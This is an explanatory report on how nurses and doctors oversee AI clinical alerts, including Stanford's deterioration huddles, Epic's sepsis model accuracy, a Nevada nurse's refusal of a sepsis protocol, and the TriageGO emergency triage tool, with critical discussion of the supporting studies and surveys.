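Li and colleagues interviewed staff before they designed the alert. Nurses and other non-physicians said that when they disagreed with a doctor about a patient's risk, they often did not feel able to act. An alert gives a nurse a reason to call that doesn't depend on the nurse's standing with the doctor. Li and colleagues describe the AI as a "dispassionate mediator", and they wanted the nurse and doctor to meet even when neither agreed with the prediction.

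Doctors often complained that the alert told them nothing new. The designers answered that doctors who already knew a patient was at risk had often not acted. Ron Li, who led the project, told Armitage that the model triggers "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened" (*How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*, 2024).

Suppose the feverish 74-year-old woman has moved to a general ward and her score passes 65 one afternoon. Her nurse saw her cough and splutter over lunch. Her doctor, on another floor, knows that her chest X-ray was clear that morning. The index does little more than determine when the two of them talk. Together, these facts suggest that food has gone into her lungs since the X-ray, which neither of them would have worked out alone.

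The huddle also makes oversight easier than Duke's phone call did. One of the two people is at the bedside and can check the patient. Either can disagree with the alert, and a false alarm leads to a conversation instead of an unnecessary drug. The software lists the measurements that raised the score, so staff can spot an old or mistaken reading.

But most of these conversations will be about patients who were not going to deteriorate in the next 18 hours, and Li told Armitage that staff were worried about alert fatigue. The huddle also does not help patients whom the index misses, and they could be worse off than before if staff start to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. Li and colleagues accepted that the index could not replace the ward's existing checks.

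### Who took part

In the first year, the index flagged 313 of 3,022 hospital stays on the first two wards. The team aimed for a documented huddle in half of the flagged stays because it expected staff to reasonably decide that some patients did not need one. The wards generally met that target, and completion rose after the team made the form easier to use. By mid-2022, Stanford Medicine put adherence at about 70%.

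These figures come mostly from nurses. Every completed huddle record included a nurse's contribution, while doctors' documentation was "minimal". In a survey of 19 junior doctors, half said they responded to alerts by contacting or visiting the nurse, and half said they took no action themselves, usually because they had just seen the patient. However, 64% said the nurse also contacted them. Li and colleagues point out that the rate may also be too low, since staff didn't record every huddle properly.

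Of the 30 nurses who answered a survey on the first ward, nearly all thought the process added value, and about 90% said it changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often or more thoroughly, and charge nurses rearranged assignments around them. These changes could help patients even if the doctor never joined a huddle.

### Patients just below and just above 65

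*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on how the system affects patients. Several of the researchers had also helped design the system. They studied 9,938 patients on four wards between January 2021 and November 2022. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off, because flagged patients as a group are sicker than unflagged ones.

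A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. In the invented example that follows, "escalated" means that the patient needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

| Highest score | 62 | 63 | 64 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients escalated | 30% | 31% | 32% | 24% | 25% | 26% |

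On each side of the threshold, the rate rises by one percentage point for every point of the score. Extending the left-hand trend to 65 gives 33%, the rate we would expect there without an alert. Extending the right-hand trend back to 65 gives 23%. The gap between them is the alert's estimated effect at the threshold, a fall of 10 percentage points. Comparing the average on each side (31% and 25%) would have given a fall of only 6 points, because the patients on the right were already sicker.

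Gallo and colleagues analyzed the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. They estimated that the intervention reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

The design depends on patients with scores just above and below 65 being alike apart from the alert. Consistent with this, age and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold. The researchers also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores had been calculated but not shown to anyone, and found no significant gap at the threshold. If the fall had been an artefact of how the index works, it should have appeared there too. However, the result was sensitive to the range of scores included. With a range wider than 9 points on each side, the estimate still favoured the alert, but the interval included zero.

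The study found no difference in deaths. The estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so the study was far too small to show whether the alert affects deaths.

The outcome that did improve is partly a count of staff decisions. A doctor who asks the intensive care team for advice during a huddle may not need to call a rapid response team an hour later. That could be because the patient stayed well, or only because help came by a route the study did not count. Transfers to intensive care are harder to explain this way, but their apparent fall of 7.5 points was not statistically significant on its own.

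### What the estimate leaves open

Every patient who crossed the threshold got the score, the messages, the nurses' extra attention and the prompt to huddle. No group had only the alert or only the huddle. Gallo and colleagues say they tested all the parts together and cannot tell which one worked. The result is consistent with Li's view that the conversation is what helps, but closer watching of flagged patients by nurses could have produced the same result.

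The original plan, described by Holdsworth and colleagues, was to introduce the deterioration alert in two stages. Only doctors would receive it at first, and nurses would then join them one ward at a time. Comparing the stages might have shown what including nurses added. However, the system that Gallo and colleagues evaluated alerted both doctors and nurses from the start.

The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65. The alert may help less at a score of 90, when a patient may be so obviously ill that the team is already at the bedside, or at 30, when there is little risk to reduce. Of the 771 patients in the study's table who reached 65, 421 had scores too high to enter the main analysis, so the study provides little evidence about more than half of the patients who triggered the alert. It also doesn't show that lowering the threshold to 50 would help the additional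 patients who would then trigger it.

### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the same index but sends the warning to its rapid response team instead. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at about 60. A red score sends a message straight to the team's phones. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the message gives the main reason for the alert. The software holds back alerts for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, and for those who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

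Stanford's alert brings together two people who already know the patient, while this one brings in critical care staff from outside the ward. They have more expertise in emergencies but know less about the patient.

The group's researchers published their results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that they studied 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. More rapid response calls were part of how this system was meant to work, whereas Stanford counted fewer calls as a success.

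The mortality figures are striking, and the study is far larger than Stanford's. It also covers a useful mix of two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching hospitals (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). But it is a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the COMPOSER study.

Some of the fall clearly came from differences between the patients. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures and 18% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so the differences they could measure accounted for about a quarter of the apparent benefit. There may be other differences that they could not measure.

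The choice of patients could also have made the result look better than it was. The study followed people whose scores reached the high-risk band, and the index depends on what nurses record. If trained staff began taking and recording observations more often, the index may have picked up milder or briefer episodes, which would lower average mortality in the high-risk group even if no one's treatment improved. This is speculation, but a before-and-after comparison is vulnerable to this problem, while Stanford's design mostly avoids it.

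Extra rapid response visits are also unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Even after adjustment, there were roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while about 12 more patients per 100 had a rapid response call. If those calls were the only cause, they would have saved more than one life for every four extra patients seen, which is hard to believe. Earlier visits to patients who would have had one anyway might account for some of the rest. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". He may well be right, but the study did not test this, and Pennic's claim that the study "proved" the effect of the messages goes too far.

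Gallo and colleagues cite a less encouraging trial from 2014. It randomised individual patients to automated deterioration alerts sent to a rapid response team and found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

### How accurate is the index?

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The main measure was the chance that a patient who died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours had a higher score than a patient who did neither, so guessing would get 50%. The Epic index got 81%, fifth of the six. The best, a machine learning score called eCART, got 90%. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out without a computer, got 83%.

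The Epic index's warnings were correct 14.5% of the time at matched high-risk thresholds, compared with 19.1% for NEWS and 23.3% for eCART. The typical warning time was one hour for the Epic index and eight for NEWS. The researchers counted every missed patient as zero hours' warning, which lowered the Epic index's figure because it missed nearly half.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts scores or hospital stays. The 14.5% figure treats each recalculated score as a separate prediction, but a ward team experiences alerts patient by patient. By the researchers' counts, deterioration occurred in about 24% of the stays that the Epic index flagged as high risk and 22% of those that NEWS flagged. NEWS flagged 67% of the patients who deteriorated, compared with 54% for the Epic index, but it also flagged more patients overall.

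Edelson and colleagues disclose that two of them hold a patent on eCART and that Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company behind it. These interests are a reason for caution about eCART's better performance. They matter less for the finding that NEWS outperformed the Epic index, since the patent gives the researchers no stake in NEWS. The researchers also acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. Epic has not published its own development study, so hospitals have to rely on outside tests like these.

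This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because a mediocre score can still pick out some patients who benefit from a conversation, and Li's argument never depended on the index being good. But accuracy limits how much the huddle can achieve. Edelson and colleagues calculate that Stanford's threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations at Yale. The other 70% would have led to a huddle only if somebody was worried enough to start one. A hospital that likes the Stanford approach should therefore consider triggering the same huddle with a better score, or with NEWS, which is free.

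For now, the huddle looks like a promising safeguard because it is cheap and makes someone who can examine the patient responsible for judging the alert. The evidence for it is one fairly imprecise estimate from one hospital. Gallo and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may be impractical for many hospitals, but larger groups can run them. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial of a different warning system, based on nurses' notes and records, that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in those without. A trial of that size could give some wards the alert alone and others the alert with a huddle.

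## A nurse's refusal to follow a sepsis alert

At Duke, San Diego and Stanford, an alert led to a phone call, a message or a conversation, and a clinician assessed the patient before any treatment began. Nurse Adam Hart says that at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis alert led directly to an instruction for him to treat the patient, and that he refused.

### Two versions of one nurse's account

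The fuller version appeared in Scientific American in February 2026. A few years earlier, Hart was helping out in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Following hospital protocol, the charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

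When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Patients on dialysis have failing kidneys and cannot easily get rid of extra fluid, so Hart warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

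Hart had already told the story to the Associated Press, in a report Euronews published as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). In that version, he raised his concern with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol, but the report doesn't mention a refusal. It also describes the patient receiving a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, whereas in Scientific American's account the doctor ordered dopamine instead of fluids. The doctor may have ordered both, or Hart may have misremembered details of a busy shift from years before.

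The story is believable and detailed, but it is one person's account. Neither version includes the charge nurse's or the physician's side, or the patient's records, and neither reports whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case and that it views AI as "one of the many tools that supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the software's developer as unknown, so accuracy figures for any particular product may not apply to this alert.

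### How a warning becomes an order

In Nevada, the software turned a risk score into a flag, and a protocol attached a treatment to the flag. The charge nurse then instructed Hart to give a patient that treatment. Each step made the message more definite without adding any information about her. By the time it reached Hart, the message no longer indicated how likely sepsis was, and he could only comply or disobey.

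Hart had much of what oversight needs. He had examined the patient, knew what a dialysis catheter meant, and had time to look before acting, but he lacked the authority to change the plan. The charge nurse had more authority but kept to the alert even after Hart mentioned the catheter. The physician could decide, but got involved only after overhearing them. If the physician had been in another room, Hart would have had to give the fluids, keep refusing, or go and find someone.

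The alert may well have been correct. An elderly woman with very low blood pressure could easily have had sepsis, and a more accurate model might have flagged her too. If Hart is right about the danger, the mistake was attaching the same treatment to every alert. The protocol needed an exception for dialysis patients, or at least a rule that a nurse's objection goes straight to a doctor.

Hospitals have good reasons to link alerts to protocols. A protocol lets nurses start treatment before a doctor arrives, and fast treatment matters in sepsis. Hospitals also want good results on SEP-1, the federally reported measure of bundle completion. The American Hospital Association's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* presents a case study from Mednition, which sells an AI tool for triage nurses. The Glendale hospital combined the tool with a nurse-led protocol,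 and its SEP-1 compliance rose from 54% to 90%. However, SEP-1 counts completed steps, so giving fluids to a patient who shouldn't receive them may still count toward compliance.

Rigid sepsis protocols also predate AI. A nurse quoted by the University of California recalls a time when every emergency patient went through the full sepsis protocol, whether or not they needed it, and credits an AI model with weeding out patients who are not seriously at risk. In a department like that, an alert could reduce unnecessary treatment. The important design choice is what the alert triggers. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert in two children's emergency departments that prompts staff to call a huddle, so they talk before deciding on treatment.

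### A blood test, a chest sensor and a monitoring centre

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a similar conflict, which Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test was negative for sepsis.

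UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that its protocols were recommended but not required, that nurses should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they acted blatantly against standards of care. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a protocol works as an order if nurses believe it is compulsory, whatever the written policy allows. A hospital can find out whether its nurses believe this by asking its night staff what they would do if they disagreed with an alert.

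Beebe's case is a weaker example of harm than Hart's. A blood test costs money and carries a small risk of infection, but it is a reasonable way to check an uncertain warning, and a negative result does not mean the test was a mistake. The large dose of fluid in Nevada was a treatment with a serious risk for that patient.

Beebe also told Scientific American about the BioButton, a small chest-worn sensor that UC Davis Health introduced on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 to track patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing continuously. She said its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and she often followed them up and found nothing. When nurses asked how quickly they had to respond, managers had few clear answers. Managers said the device could help catch bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe pointed out that early signs of such bleeding include slurred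 speech and difficulty waking the patient, which the sensor did not measure.

UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says the hospital found that nurses were noticing the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital says it tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. The two explanations are similar. The episode is partly a success for oversight, since the hospital ran a pilot and acted on the result, but nurses still had to answer the alerts for that year. No protocol required treatment in response to the alerts, so the case illustrates the burden of vague warnings but provides little evidence about overrides.

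Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, complains about a hospital policy that requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell, who serves on the rapid response team, estimates that about half of these alerts are false. The evaluations take staff away from patients they already know to be at high risk. In *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the nurses' union magazine, Mitchell said that following up on false alerts could take close to an hour, including a call to the attending physician and written reports from both the nurse and the physician. Kaiser told Scientific American that its AI monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

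The claim that half of the alerts are false is one nurse's estimate, and it is unclear what Mitchell counts as false. If the estimate is right, Kaiser's alerts are correct far more often than Duke's, where about four in five red cards were false alarms. An alert that is right half the time easily justifies a quick look at the patient, but it may not justify a response that takes an hour and two reports. Kaiser could keep the same model and shorten the response.

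Of these cases, only Hart's and Beebe's involve a nurse who felt obliged to obey an alert against their own judgement. Journalists chose all of these nurses because the nurses had something to report. Beebe is also a union representative, and Mitchell appeared in the union's magazine, so their accounts cannot show how common the Nevada pattern is.

### What surveys of nurses add

National Nurses United surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Besides the 40% who could not change a predictive score, it reported that 29% could not change software-generated assessments, such as pain scores and wound assessments. The 29% figure applies only to respondents at workplaces with devices that capture images or sound from patients. Hwang's article omits this restriction and presents the 29% as nurses who could not override AI when they disagreed with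 it.

A nurse who cannot change a score of 80 in the record may still be free to decide that the patient is fine. An earlier survey by the same union, which Becker's Hospital Review also summarises, is closer to Hart's situation. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The nurses who said they could not override it number roughly 78, or about 7% of all respondents.

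A random sample of 2,300 nurses would give percentages accurate to within about two points, but the union's announcement does not describe random sampling or give a response rate. Nurses with a bad experience had more reason to reply, and a larger sample would not fix this bias. Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of AI at work. Surveys like these can show that some nurses cannot override a tool and can suggest which tools to investigate, but they cannot establish that 40% of American nurses, or 7%, are in that position.

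Surveys by other sponsors have found more favorable views of AI. In McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, 64% of the nurses surveyed wanted more AI tools in their work. McKinsey, a consultancy, later surveyed more than 500 nurses and concluded that hospitals should redesign nursing work from end to end, which is the kind of project consultancies sell. These results do not really conflict with the union's, because nurses can want both more tools and the power to overrule them.

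The newest contribution is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published in November, from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of how companies and hospitals deploy AI. Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. Focus groups are a good way to learn what nurses encounter during a shift, and these produced a list of tools that a survey writer might not have thought to ask about. The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose day is a composite of real nurses' experiences.

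Wells and Park support their claim about responsibility by citing the National Nurses United survey and the Scientific American article, so the three sources are not fully independent confirmation. AI Now also describes its health care research as "action-oriented", and its three detailed case studies concern scheduling, patient monitoring and charting.

Hospitals could replace much of this guesswork with their own records. If nurses logged each protocol step they declined, their reason, and what happened to the patient, a hospital could count justified and harmful refusals. It would also need to review cases where nurses complied, because a log of refusals would not include nurses who followed the algorithm against their own observations. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and union official who trains others, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over what they observe.

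### The dispute over Epic's sepsis model

How much freedom nurses need to disagree depends partly on how often the alerts are wrong. The longest argument about this concerns Epic's sepsis model, whose first version came out in 2018. Hwang reports that Beebe's sepsis alerts at UC Davis came from the hospital's Epic records.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured how often a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

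In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more patients with sepsis, and the model had already missed two-thirds of them at the low one. Changing the threshold would not change the 63% figure, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

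A second criticism was that the model repeated what clinicians already suspected. Michigan researchers tested it on 77,000 adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a figure of 87% when they counted scores from every stage of the stay. The figure was 47% when they counted only scores from before treatment began, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues' *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The model was therefore no better than chance at the point when a warning would have been most useful.

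In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, without showing the scores to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, without local training. The last column below gives the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches about 60% of cases.

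| Source | Version | Hospitals | Septic patient scores higher | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | First | Four US health systems | 65–84% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, locally trained | Four US health systems | 82–92% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, locally trained | Nine in one system | 89% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, standard | Three in one system | 86% | 14.5% |

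The second version is clearly better than the first, outperforming it at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. It also seems to depend less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its ranking accuracy fell only slightly, to between 80% and 90%. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they used the first antibiotic or culture order as the cut-off, but a drop from 89% to 75% when they used the first lactate test.

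Epic points to this improvement when critics cite older results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the company's tools and reported 65% for the sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of those tests were of its first-generation models. That is a fair objection, but in August 2025, by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 were using the second.

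Even the second version produces many false alarms, and the number nurses see depends on how the hospital manages repeat alerts. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues counted about six false alerts for each correct one when they judged each hospital stay once, and about 24 when they judged the scores as they arose. Silencing the alert for eight hours after it first appeared made the model's predictions almost useless, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later correct one. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend silencing to reduce the load on staff. Hospitals should test the silencing rule as carefully as they test the model.

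Better predictions may still not help patients. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found improved outcomes with its sepsis model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one such study, which reported 44% lower odds of death after a hospital introduced the alert. The study identified patients from billing codes and compared those treated before and after the alert was introduced. Staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group.

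Wong and colleagues suggest using team huddles or a check by the bedside nurse to separate true alerts from false ones. This is a sensible use of the model, because 74% to 87% of flagged patients at their four sites did not have sepsis. Giving every flagged patient a large dose of fluid by rule would require a much more accurate model, and even then the woman with the dialysis catheter would need an exception.

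## TriageGO: AI advice to triage nurses in three emergency departments

TriageGO is used earlier than the sepsis and deterioration alerts, which concern patients already under care. It recommends an urgency level for each patient in the few minutes when a triage nurse decides who can wait. The nurse accepts or changes that level, and the record keeps both the recommendation and the nurse's decision. Hospitals can therefore count how often nurses agree with the software, but agreement is a poor measure of how well nurses supervise it.

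### Five levels and a recommendation

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients into five levels. *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (ACEP Now, 2023), by TriageGO developers Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, explains what the levels mean for patients. Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate "fast track" for quick treatment and discharge. The 50% to 70% of patients assigned to level 3 face long waits and an uncertain course. Nurses choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 mainly by estimating how many tests and treatments a patient will need, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the illness is.

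Triage mistakes are common. *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* (Brooks) reports a study of more than five million visits to 21 hospitals, in which nurses overestimated the urgency of 28.9% of patients and underestimated it for 3.3%. Underestimating urgency is more dangerous, and only 66% of the patients in the study who needed life-stabilising treatment had been assigned triage level 1 or 2.

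*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how TriageGO works. The nurse enters the usual information: age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint and vital signs. The software adds the active medical problems in the patient's record. A model trained on that hospital's own past patients then estimates three probabilities:

- death in hospital or admission to intensive care
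- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

If either of the first two is high enough, TriageGO recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommendation and a short, plain-language explanation of what drove it, and then assigns the level.

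### A man with a sore shoulder

A nurse can notice signs of illness that TriageGO misses. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man walks into a crowded department and says his shoulder and upper back have hurt since he moved some furniture. His vital signs are normal, and his record lists no medical problems because he hasn't seen a doctor for years. TriageGO recommends level 4 and gives the normal vital signs and the arrival on foot as the reasons. But the nurse sees that he is grey, sweating and unable to get comfortable. She suspects a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and wants to give him level 2.

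The model's inputs don't include skin colour or sweat. In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), an article about an early version at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, triage coordinator Sophia Henry said the computer might rate a patient "a rock-solid 4" when the nurse could see that the patient was sicker. The triage nurse has information that doesn't come from the software, whereas Duke's relay nurse mostly lacked such information. But the triage nurse has little time to use it, because triage should take five minutes at most.

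Her authority may also be limited. Hinson told Brooks that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from its recommendation. Under that rule, the nurse can give the man level 3 but not level 2, and level 3 patients wait. To get him seen at once, she has to persuade the charge nurse or a physician. The rule probably prevents some careless errors, but it also blocks the largest disagreements, which a hospital most needs to hear about. A hospital could limit how far nurses lower a patient's urgency but not how far they raise it. Unlike the nurse in Nevada, she isn't refusing an instruction to treat, but she still needs someone else's help to act on what she has seen.

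Nurses can be wrong too. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes a rival tool, KATE, at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. A manager there recalled a nurse who disagreed with KATE's assessment of how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the assessment had been right. The story is persuasive, and staff will probably remember it better than the times a nurse was right to overrule the software.

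### Before and after at Yale New Haven

Andrew Taylor of Yale and colleagues published the main evaluation of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. They compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system, which adopted it in stages between May 2021 and April 2023. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length, reports a total of 176,648 visits, but the counts Levin and colleagues report for the two periods add up to 174,648.

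| Level the nurse assigned | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

In the study's most encouraging result, nurses also got better at identifying patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care. A department could improve on that measure by assigning level 2 to far more patients, but at Yale New Haven the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell, so the improvement suggests that nurses were sorting patients better.

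The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the fall to TriageGO. Estimates for the sickest patients vary more. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that they waited over two hours less before going to critical care. A webinar notice, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, reports a median reduction of 58 minutes in their "time-to-care", which may be a different interval. It also reports that the time to initial care fell by 33%. In *How Yale New Haven is Enhancing Emergency Care with AI*, Beckman Coulter, the company that bought TriageGO, advertises a four-hour reduction for patients with chest pain in the time to cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine or open the heart's arteries.

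These results come from a before-and-after comparison, which has the same weakness here as at San Diego and in New Jersey. The 180-day windows also compare opposite halves of the year. If the first and last departments started using TriageGO at the two ends of the rollout, in May and April, both compared a winter with the following summer. The earliest "before" period also fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Statistical adjustment can correct for some of this but probably not all. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so we don't know whether better triage led to better recoveries.

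Many of the researchers also have ties to the product. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that Levin co-founded the company behind TriageGO and that Hinson was its chief medical officer before Beckman Coulter acquired it. Hinson is a co-author of the *NEJM AI* paper. Levin and colleagues disclose that both men work for a subsidiary of Danaher, Beckman Coulter's parent company, and are entitled to royalties. They also disclose that Taylor has research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a team with no stake in the product should repeat the study, preferably with departments that start using the tool at randomly chosen times.

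### What agreement can and cannot show

The software prompted nurses to indicate whether they agreed with its recommendation, and Taylor and colleagues compared nurses by how often they agreed. Nurses who often agreed generally outperformed the software working alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than the software on every measure.

The study doesn't show that nurses would do better by agreeing with the software more often, because the same pattern could appear even if they ignored its advice. Suppose the software correctly judges whether a patient is at high risk 80% of the time, and two nurses who never look at its advice are right 90% and 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the software's, the better nurse will agree with it 74% of the time (both right in 72% of cases, both wrong in 2%) and the weaker nurse 62% of the time. As in the study, the nurse who agrees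 more does better than the software, and the nurse who agrees less does worse. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who agreed more may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support software).

The comparison is still informative because a nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the software. The nurses who agreed with it often did better than that, so their disagreements must on balance have improved triage, which is some evidence of real oversight. The other nurses' disagreements on balance made triage worse. Telling them to agree more might raise their average performance, but it would also suppress their correct overrides. Showing them how their overrides turned out seems a better remedy.

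An overall agreement rate is much less informative. At Johns Hopkins in 2017, nurses accepted 85% of recommendations and overrode 15%. Two hospitals with that same rate could have very different oversight. The table compares two invented hospitals that each triage 1,000 patients. At both, the software is wrong about 100 patients, and overriding wrong advice always corrects the error.

| | Careful nurses | Nurses who override at random |
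|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 150 | 150 |
| Software errors corrected | 80 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Correct advice rejected | 70 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Patients at the wrong level | 90 | 220 |

Without nurses, 100 patients would be assigned the wrong triage level. The careful nurses reduce that number only slightly because they also reject much correct advice, though they may still prevent much more harm if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones. An agreement rate of 99% would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that nurses are accepting its advice to get through a long queue faster.

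To tell these apart, a hospital needs to know what the nurse thought before seeing the advice and what happened to the patient. It could hide the recommendation for a random sample of patients until the nurse has chosen a level, and compare the nurse's level and the tool's with the patient's outcome. Johns Hopkins did part of this by asking nurses to record why they overrode a recommendation, and the developers used the reasons to revise the tool. Hinson told Brooks that a nurse should also hear when someone she placed at level 4 soon ended up in intensive care.

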